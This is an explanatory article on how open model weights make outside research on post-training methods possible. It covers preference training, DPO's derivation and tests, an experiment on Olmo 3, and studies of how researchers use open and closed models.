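# Open model weights and outside research on post-training methods

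## Model weights, post-training and degrees of access

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned during training. Some companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, and people can use these closed models only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Other companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

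The degree of access to a model matters for research on post-training, which turns a model that has learned to continue text into an assistant that follows instructions, declines some requests and works through problems. To test a new post-training method, a researcher has to train a model with it. Few universities can afford to train a large model from scratch, so research outside the big laboratories usually starts from weights that someone else has released.

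Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, although more computing power in the initial training still helps. By their developers' own accounts, two releases from the autumn of 2026 fit this pattern. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, made Kimi K3.1 Pro by putting far more computing power into the post-training of the earlier Kimi K3, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent. The French company Mistral credits the gains of Mistral Large 4 over a preview version to three more weeks of reinforcement learning, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом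 параметров* (2026).

### Weights and the probability of an answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Its architecture specifies a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers used in them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.

The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The software then draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

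The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer is "It is Paris", which here counts as three tokens (real systems add a token that marks the end). Suppose also that the model gives these probabilities:

- "It", after the prompt: 0.5
- "is", after the prompt and "It": 0.8
- "Paris", after the prompt and "It is": 0.9

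The answer as a whole has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Researchers nearly always work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log 0.5 + log 0.8 + log 0.9 ≈ −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02

This sum is the log-probability of the answer. Adding logarithms avoids multiplying hundreds of small probabilities, which can produce a number too small for the computer to store. No term can be above zero, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, even when the long answers are better.

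Training changes the weights, which changes these numbers. If a round of training raised the probability of "It" from 0.5 to 0.7 and left the other two unchanged, the log-probability of the answer would rise by log(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34. This difference between an answer's log-probability under the new weights and under the old ones measures how far training has moved the model on that answer. Several of the main post-training methods use it in their formulas.

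### The stages of training

Pretraining uses trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model has most of the knowledge that the finished assistant will have, but it only continues text. After a question, it may well write another question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

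Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example answers, written by people or by another model. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. SFT raises the log-probability of the example answers, which also makes similar answers to other prompts more likely. It mainly changes the form of the model's output, so that the model replies to questions in the style of the examples. But imitating examples doesn't teach the model which of two decent answers is better.

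Training on preferences supplies that information. The data are preference pairs: a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. In the earlier recipe, developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score *r*. They fit it so that the probability of answer A beating answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

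Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Reinforcement learning follows, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model writes answers to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes the tokens of answers that beat expectations more likely and those of the rest less likely, with a limit on how far any one step can go. What it tries to maximise, on average over the answers *y* to prompts *x*, is

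r(x, y) − β [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the checkpoint from which this stage began. The bracket is the same gap as in the Paris example, and β sets how strongly drift from the reference is penalised. Without that penalty, training tends to produce odd text that the reward model scores too highly. PPO also needs a lot of memory, since the usual setup holds four networks at once: the model, its reference, the reward model and a fourth that estimates the expected score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, trains on the preference pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

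Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. It uses problems whose answers the program can check, such as sums with a known result or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts, the program typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its R1 model this way with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The stage mostly changes what a model writes before it answers. The working gets longer, with more checks and fresh starts, and accuracy on checkable problems rises. RLVR has much less direct effect on tone or tact, because nobody has a program that can check them. Developers often repeat or mix these stages, so the order given here is only the usual one.

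### Degrees of access

What outsiders can study about a model depends on how much access its developer gives them. The most limited form of access is a chat interface, such as Anthropic's website claude.ai. It offers Claude Fable 5.2, which the company released on 9 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A chat product may add instructions and filters that the user cannot see.

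An API lets a program send requests in bulk to a named version of a model, which is enough to measure behaviour over thousands of prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The developer still decides which controls users have. According to TecAdmin, users of the Fable 5.2 API cannot turn off the model's reasoning, and Anthropic tells them to omit the settings that control how each token is sampled.

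With a fine-tuning API, a customer uploads training examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model and runs it for that customer. OpenAI offered this for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The customer also chooses a few settings, but the training algorithm is normally the developer's and the weights stay on the developer's machines, so a researcher cannot use the API to test a new training method.

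Because its weights are open, anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can compute the log-probability of any answer, alter any weight and write a new training objective. The remaining obstacle is hardware. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model's size as about 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at a time. At one byte per weight, a single copy would take up about 2.8 terabytes.

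A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, and usually with intermediate checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released Olmo 3 this way. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the Olmo models, gives NVIDIA's Nemotron models as an intermediate case because they come with much of their data but not all of it.

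"Open weights" does not mean "open source". A programmer with a program's source code can read it, change it and rebuild the program. Weights are closer to the built program. Someone who has the weights can run and modify them, but cannot reproduce them without the training data and code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Some licences also restrict commercial use, which no open-source licence may do. For experimenters, the missing data are usually the bigger problem, because without them it is unclear what the model had learned before the experiment began.

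### Releases that mattered for research

The table lists the releases that most shaped outside research, followed by the large releases of 2026. Most of the dates come from Lambert.

| Date | Release | Developer | What it gave researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Nov 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Four sizes, up to 1.5 billion weights, released in stages |
| Feb 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | Strong base models, at first for approved researchers only; copies soon spread online |
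| Apr 2023 | Pythia | EleutherAI | Fully open models in many sizes, with checkpoints from throughout training |
| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Base and chat versions, with a long account of the preference training |
| Sep 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral | A capable base model small enough for one graphics card |
| Sep 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | Base models from 0.5 to 72 billion weights |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | A reasoning model with a report on its reinforcement learning |
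| Nov 2025 | Olmo 3 | Ai2 | A fully open reasoning model |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | The starting point for K3.1 Pro |
| Aug or Sep 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | The top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October |
| Oct 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion weights, 42 billion active at a time |
| Nov 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Weights for a model that differs from K3 chiefly in post-training |

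The date of GLM-5.3 is uncertain because Lambert lists it under August, while Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, gives 4 September. The table leaves out Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model whose weights Mistral had released by 1 November, and Amazon's Ergo, which was available by early December.

The size of the newer models changes who can experiment on them. A university group could train Mistral 7B or the smaller Qwen2.5 models on a few graphics cards. Meta's open version of Muse Spark can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, as CNA reported. Training it is another matter, since ordinary training methods need room for several further numbers per weight. The usefulness of a family of models to researchers therefore depends a good deal on its small members. Alibaba's Qwen family has many, and developers had built more than 170,000 derived models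 on it by late 2026, according to a Hugging Face report that the Chinese news site Phoenix summarised in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). (Hugging Face runs the site where most open weights appear.)

### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of the lag compare the test scores of finished models. They do not measure whether two models respond similarly to the same training.

The broadest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the capability score, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and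 GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch's four-month estimate depends on a lenient test, which counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of resampled comparisons. Had Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag would have been six months. Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, its private tests may inflate the gap, because they often reach open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. Four months seems nearer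 the bottom of the plausible range than the middle.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured only offensive cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. From these results, AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and it warns against applying either figure to other skills.

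The cyber gap has not clearly kept shrinking, either. As of April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen, and no open model it tested had matched them. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. That figure comes from a different index, so it may reflect the change in measurement as much as any change in the models.

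The most recent general figure is shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the researcher and author Sebastian Raschka compared scores as of 3 December 2026 and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. This count goes up by one every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot had released the K3.1 Pro weights 29 days earlier, on 4 November, so the lag at release was about 64 days.

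## What an outside researcher can do with the weights

In a typical post-training experiment, researchers train several copies of the same model checkpoint in different ways and compare the results. Nearly every step depends on calculations inside the model that researchers mostly can't see through chat interfaces or ordinary APIs.

### The operations in a training experiment

Preference training uses pairs of existing answers, one preferred to the other. For each pair, the software has to compute how probable the current model makes both answers, including the worse one, which the model might never write itself. With the weights, the software can feed in the prompt and the answer together and get the answer's log-probability in a single pass. An ordinary API returns only the text the model generates from a prompt. Some services also return probabilities for that text, but Michaelov, Arnett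 and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, knew of no current closed model that gives them for tokens the user chooses. Repeatedly sampling answers to estimate the probability wouldn't work either, because a 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 6 × 10^−61 and would never turn up.

Researchers can also compute gradients. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and the gradient measures, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Software computes the gradient by working backwards through the model's multiplications, which requires the weights and the intermediate results. It then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. This operation matters most to people who invent post-training methods, because a new method is very often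 a new formula for the loss.

The researcher must also control the starting checkpoint. If one method starts from a plain SFT model and another from a finished assistant, a difference in their final scores is weak evidence about the methods, because the assistant has already been through preference training. Companies with closed models generally sell the finished assistant. Methods such as PPO and DPO also need the starting checkpoint as their reference model.

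During training, the researcher can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every few hundred steps and test each one. If the model gets worse at arithmetic, the researcher can use these tests to find when the decline began, which the final score alone can't show.

Activations are the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay the same. A researcher can compare activations before and after training to look for the parts of the network that the training altered, then change those parts to see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

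Finally, someone else can rerun the experiment years later, because a downloaded file of weights doesn't change. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) evaluates only open-weight models for this reason. A developer can still withdraw a model or replace the files online, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to keep their own copy where they can. They also recommend recording the hardware and software, since both can alter a model's output slightly.

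### An experiment on Olmo 3

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, October 2026) used most of these operations. Its goal was to fix a weakness in DPO, which treats every token of a rejected answer alike. DPO trains a model to make the preferred answer in a pair more probable relative to the rejected one. If a rejected solution has four correct lines of arithmetic and one wrong line, DPO penalizes all five.

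The team, at the Politehnica university in Bucharest, gave each token of the rejected answer its own weight (a multiplier in the loss, separate from the model's weights). In ordinary DPO, the rejected answer enters the loss through the difference between its log-probability under the model in training and under the reference model. That difference is a sum over tokens, and GAW-PO multiplies each term by a number *w*_t:

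Σ_t *w*_t [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here *y*_t is the token at position *t* of the rejected answer, and *y*_<t stands for the tokens before it. Setting every *w*_t to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

To choose *w*_t, the researchers computed the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that token more probable. They did the same for the preferred answer in the pair and took the dot product of the two gradients. A large positive result means that the token and the preferred answer call for similar changes to the model, so a penalty on the token would also damage the preferred answer. They repeated the comparison with the average gradient of all preferred answers in the dataset and kept the higher of the two results as the token's score, s_t. The multiplier is then

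*w*_t = 1 / (1 + e^(s_t / m))

where *m* is the largest absolute score in that rejected answer. The fraction s_t / m always lies between −1 and 1, so the multiplier lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. Every token therefore gets a smaller penalty than in ordinary DPO, and tokens that agree with the preferred answer get the smallest.

Calculating a separate gradient over all seven billion weights for every rejected token would have taken far too much compute, so the researchers measured the gradients on an adapter, a set of about 160 million weights derived from the main components of the original ones. They used the adapter only for these measurements and trained the full model afterwards.

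They started from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which Ai2 had released along with the preference data for its next stage of training. They kept the English pairs with a single exchange and no more than 2,048 tokens, about 209,000 pairs or 80 per cent of the data. Computing the multipliers took about 63 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour) and was done once for the whole dataset. Each training run took about 40 GPU-hours. No fine-tuning API would have allowed this experiment, because even those that offer DPO don't let users set the penalty on a single token.

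On 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and general knowledge, the model trained with GAW-PO averaged 41.99 per cent, compared with 39.86 for the starting checkpoint, 41.02 for ordinary DPO and 41.34 for the best of six other methods. GAW-PO came first on eight of the tests. It beat DPO by 4.4 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks and by 3.4 on a coding test, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 3.5 points below DPO and also below the starting checkpoint.

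The average gain of 0.97 points is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers trained GAW-PO with a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times as high as DPO's. The main comparison therefore changes both the method and the learning rate.

A further experiment ran both methods at GAW-PO's higher learning rate and varied β, the setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its reference. The two methods performed about equally well at a high β, and the gap became pronounced only at 0.01 and below. At 0.002, the lowest value, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.82, which was higher than DPO's best result at any β. This experiment supports GAW-PO better than the main comparison does, though DPO might have performed better at a low β with its usual learning rate.

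The team also tested whether the choice of tokens mattered, or only the smaller penalty. It gave every rejected token the same multiplier, 0.489, the average of the GAW-PO values. At the lowest β, this model scored 45.73, so a smaller penalty by itself prevented most of the collapse. Random multipliers scored 44.46. The choice of tokens added 2.09 points over the uniform version, more than half of them from a single coding test.

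Dutulescu and colleagues tested one model family and one preference dataset, and did not measure the quality of open-ended answers. But they released their code, filtered data and training settings, and the Olmo checkpoint is public. Anyone with the hardware can run the missing comparison of DPO and GAW-PO, each at several learning rates.

### How researchers use open and closed models

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted how often published studies depend on access to weights. They chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, mainly for popularity and test scores. They then searched a large database for papers that named one of these families in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers for each family.

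This gave 557 reviews of 516 papers, because some papers named several model families. The researchers set aside papers that only mentioned a model or only prompted it. They read the rest and recorded a use only where they found a passage in the paper to support it. In 258 of the 557 reviews, the work needed the weights.

Of those 258 papers, 67 per cent involved fine-tuning a model, 27 per cent examining its internals and 27 per cent compressing it to make it smaller or cheaper to run. Smaller shares involved modifying a model in other ways, continuing its pretraining or combining it with another model. Many papers involved several of these uses, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

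The 67 per cent is a share of papers that the researchers had already selected for needing weights, so it does not mean that two-thirds of all research on open models involves fine-tuning. The share of all 557 reviews would be 31 per cent, but that isn't a good estimate of the general rate either, since many of the other papers named a model without using it.

A paper can also fine-tune a model without studying training methods. At least 149 of the 174 fine-tuning papers trained a model on new data, often to improve it in a subject such as chemistry or mathematics. The count does not show how many papers proposed a new method, though some did, such as the one that introduced SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO.

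For comparison, Miller and colleagues at CSET reviewed 195 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3. Of these, 129 used the model, all by prompting it rather than fine-tuning it. Because some APIs allowed fine-tuning, the researchers also searched for examples of it and found eight, all with older OpenAI models. They included these eight in their total of 137 papers on closed models. Since they had searched for them specifically, 8 in 137 is not an estimate of how common such work is.

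Prompting a closed model can still help post-training research by supplying training data for experiments on open models. One team in the sample used GPT-4 to produce UltraFeedback, a collection of more than a million ratings and comments on model answers, because collecting that much feedback from people would have been slow and expensive.

CSET sorts these activities into eight kinds of use. Five are possible only with the weights, two (fine-tuning and examination) mostly need them, and one (prompting) does not need them. This classification seems more reliable than the percentages, which depend heavily on the choice of papers. A paper that used Llama 2 without naming it in the abstract could not enter the sample. No model family released after April 2024 was eligible, so the count excludes the reinforcement learning research that followed DeepSeek-R1. The emphasis on popular, high-scoring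 models also left out Olmo and other models with public training data, which are especially useful for controlled experiments.

The study can't show how much of this research would have happened without open weights. University researchers worked on 87 per cent of the papers that needed weights, and company researchers worked on half. Some of the companies might have done similar work on their own models, but a university group without a pretrained model would have had few alternatives.

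### Which questions a closed model can answer

Michaelov and colleagues asked what a researcher can validly conclude from experiments on a closed model, and described three problems.

One difficulty for outside researchers, called the versioning problem, is that developers update their products, sometimes without notice, and eventually withdraw them. On a test of whether a number is prime, the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 per cent between March and June 2023. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 are now unavailable, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

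The credit assignment problem arises because a closed product contains hidden instructions and filters as well as a language model, and may also include web search or a second model. If a chatbot starts to refuse more medical questions after an update, the developer may have changed the model's training or tightened a filter, and an outside user can't tell which. This is a serious obstacle for research on post-training, which tries to connect a change in behaviour to a change in training.

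The information restriction problem is that a closed model usually returns only text. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher may want to know whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", since leaves would work and water would not. The model's most probable answer may be neither word, in which case the text doesn't show how the two compare. Asking the model which word is more likely doesn't solve the problem, because it has no direct access to its own probabilities and its reply may not match them.

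The table gives their conclusions for different research aims.

| Research aim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if users can also separate the model from the software around it | Yes |
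| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle, if the developer also provides fuller outputs | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internals | No | Sometimes, but the work may also need training data or code |

A closed model is good enough for a mathematician who wants a proof and can check it. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models in studies of how AI products affect people, because the product people use is the right thing to study. Closed models have a narrower use in post-training research. A high score from one shows that some combination of training and software can reach that level, which gives researchers a target, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

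These conclusions depend partly on the strict definition that Michaelov and colleagues use, in which a closed model is a system that takes in text and returns text. Many APIs offer somewhat more, such as dated versions and some probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues argue that these extras rarely solve the problems, because they know of no company that guarantees lasting access to old versions, and outsiders can't inspect the calculations behind the published probabilities. That seems right for current products, but the entries marked "only in principle" describe what companies choose to offer, and a company could change several of them without releasing its weights.

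They generally advise using an open-weight model whenever possible, even if a closed one has better reported scores. This is sound advice for comparing training methods, where control matters more than the highest score. It is less helpful for learning how the strongest closed systems behave, since no open model can stand in for them without further evidence.

### What the work costs

Downloading weights is usually free, but training a model requires hardware. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models, submitted to eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They used GPT-4o mini to extract details from the papers, and 229 first authors answered a survey about 312 papers.

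The projects behind accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, and most used between one and eight. The mean was about 46 because a few projects used far more. The most common processor was NVIDIA's A100, and researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others. About 36 per cent of the papers dealt mainly with post-training, which here includes adapting a model to a particular subject. Pretraining papers reported significantly more GPUs than post-training papers did.

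Four GPUs is probably an underestimate of what a project needs from start to finish. Only about one paper in six stated the number. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with what the author told them. In 46 per cent of these cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper indicated, and in 15 per cent the author had used fewer. Some of the difference seems to come from experiments left out of the final paper. The survey also relied on volunteers recruited through mailing lists and social media, so the respondents may not be typical.

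In GAW-PO, one training run of 40 GPU-hours would take about ten hours on four processors. The experiment with β compared two methods at seven settings, which makes 14 runs, or 560 GPU-hours if each took equally long. That is almost six days on four processors. It would take longer on A100s than on the newer H200s that the Bucharest team used to compute its multipliers. The median project in the survey lasted about four months, so an ordinary university group could fit in a study of this size but could not repeat every run many times.

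The largest open models need much more memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as Olmo 3 7B and uses about 15 times as many for each token. A single copy takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 A100s with 80 gigabytes each, and training would need more.

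## Direct preference optimisation and its tests on released models

A university group can do preference training on a few processors largely because of direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that, under certain assumptions, a simple loss computed on a fixed set of preference pairs has the same optimum as the older method of training a reward model and then applying PPO. The team, mostly at Stanford University, tested the loss on models that others had released. Within six months, two more teams had applied it to newer and larger ones.

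### From the reward to the loss

The derivation starts from PPO's objective, the average reward minus a penalty, set by β, for moving the model π away from its reference π_ref:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

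If the model could take on any distribution over answers at all, this problem would have an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model π* has the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible answer, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. This result follows from dividing the objective by −β, which gives a quantity to minimise, the average of log [π/π_ref] − r/β. That average equals the KL divergence of π from π*, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) doesn't depend on π, the average is smallest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*.

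Suppose only two answers exist, with reference probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 and rewards 1 and 0. With β = 1, the reward multiplies the first probability by *e*, and dividing both by Z gives about 0.40 and 0.60 for the best model. With β = 0.5, the factor is *e*², and the probabilities become 0.65 and 0.35. A smaller β therefore allows the reward to move the model further from its reference.

For a real model nobody can compute Z(x). A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 different answers of 200 tokens each, and the sum runs over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

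r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which the older recipe uses to fit its reward model, depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair reply to the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. Write *y*_w for the preferred answer, *y*_l for the rejected one and σ(z) for 1 / (1 + e^−z). The probability that people prefer the first is then

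P(*y*_w beats *y*_l) = σ( β log [π*(*y*_w | x) / π_ref(*y*_w | x)] − β log [π*(*y*_l | x) / π_ref(*y*_l | x)] )

The last step puts the model in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and adjusts its weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That means minimising the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

Loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*_w | x) / π_ref(*y*_w | x)] − β log [π(*y*_l | x) / π_ref(*y*_l | x)] )

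DPO has no separate reward model, but it still fits a reward, a point that Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as often misunderstood. The reward is β log [π/π_ref], a quantity defined for any language model π and its reference model π_ref.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function has exactly one equivalent of the form β log [π/π_ref], provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. Two reward functions are equivalent here if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, because they then imply the same preferences and the same best model. The proof concerns the exact optimum, but a real dataset usually has two answers per prompt, and the loss does not directly constrain any others. The derivation also assumes that preferences follow from a single hidden score for each answer, which may not hold when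 people disagree.

### A worked example

In an example with β = 0.1, a pair partway through training has a log-ratio of +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about 37 per cent as probable.

- Implicit rewards: 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1
- Margin: 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3
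- Modelled probability of the recorded preference: σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574
- Loss: −log 0.574 ≈ 0.554

Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the modelled probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693. Large changes in the probabilities of the two answers have therefore changed the loss only modestly. The two log-ratios would have to differ by about 29 to bring the modelled probability to 0.95 at this β.

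The gradient of the loss determines the next step:

−β σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) [∇log π(*y*_w | x) − ∇log π(*y*_l | x)]

The symbols r̂_w and r̂_l stand for the implicit rewards of the two answers. In the example, σ(−0.3) is about 0.426, and multiplying by β gives 0.043. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so the step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, both with strength 0.043 times the learning rate. If the model had ranked the pair the wrong way round, with log-ratios of −1 and +2, the factor would be 0.574 and the step about a third larger. As the margin grows, the factor shrinks towards zero and the pair has little further influence.

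This scaling matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises one log-probability and lowers the other without the scaling. On a summarisation task, the resulting model filled its summaries with the word "when".

For each pair of answers, the DPO loss uses four numbers, which are the log-probabilities of both answers under the model being trained and under the reference model. The reference model's two numbers never change, so a researcher can compute them once and store them. The other two change after every training step, and training needs their gradients. An API wouldn't provide those gradients even if it returned the log-probability of any answer the user supplied. Unlike PPO, DPO does not need the model to generate text during training, and it keeps at most two networks in memory instead of four.

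### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, all on open-weight models: GPT-2-large, the six-billion-weight GPT-J and the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia.

In the first, controlled test, the model had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier's scores to make six preference pairs per opening. They then compared DPO with PPO, unlikelihood training and further SFT on the preferred continuations, in 22 runs with different settings. DPO reached the highest reward at every distance from the reference model. It even did better than PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. The two methods have the same objective, so PPO must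 have optimised it less well.

The second task, summarising Reddit posts, used real human preferences collected for an earlier project. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J, and GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO 57 per cent, both at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. With more random sampling, PPO's results could drop to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's held up much better. Further SFT on the preferred summaries barely improved on the starting model.

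The four-point lead is less certain than the stability, because it depends on the judge. In direct comparisons of the two methods' summaries, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47 per cent of the time when the prompt asked which summary covered the important points better, and 54 per cent when it also asked for concision. People chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 favoured long, repetitive summaries more than people did, so the researchers used the concision prompt for their main results. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on 67 per cent of these comparisons, about as often as those judges agreed with one another (65 per cent).

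The researchers also tested both summarisers on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. Again with GPT-4 as the judge and at temperature zero, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time, and PPO's did so 26 per cent of the time.

The third task was dialogue. Anthropic had published 170,000 conversations, each ending with two alternative replies and a label showing which one a human preferred. No suitable SFT model existed, so the researchers made one by fine-tuning Pythia on the preferred replies, then applied DPO. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers above the dataset's preferred replies more than half the time. The only other method that came close was to sample 128 answers for every question and keep the one a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation for ordinary use. For PPO, the researchers had only a model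 that someone else had trained, and they couldn't get it to beat the untuned Pythia. This part of the paper therefore offers no fair comparison between DPO and PPO.

Only the summarisation experiment, then, directly compares DPO with PPO using human preferences and the same starting model. PPO has many settings, and one comparison at six billion weights is weak evidence about which method is better in general. The experiments do show that DPO worked with almost no tuning on three tasks and three unrelated models.

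### Zephyr

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reports that a team at Hugging Face used DPO to turn Mistral 7B into a chat assistant within a month of the model's release, without collecting any human preferences.

For SFT, the team used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A first model trained on the full set made capitalisation errors and opened replies with remarks such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitals, filtered out unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 conversations. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4 ratings of four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. The team used the highest-rated answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, partly to keep the pairs varied and the task hard. With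 β at 0.1, training took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors, or at most 64 GPU-hours.

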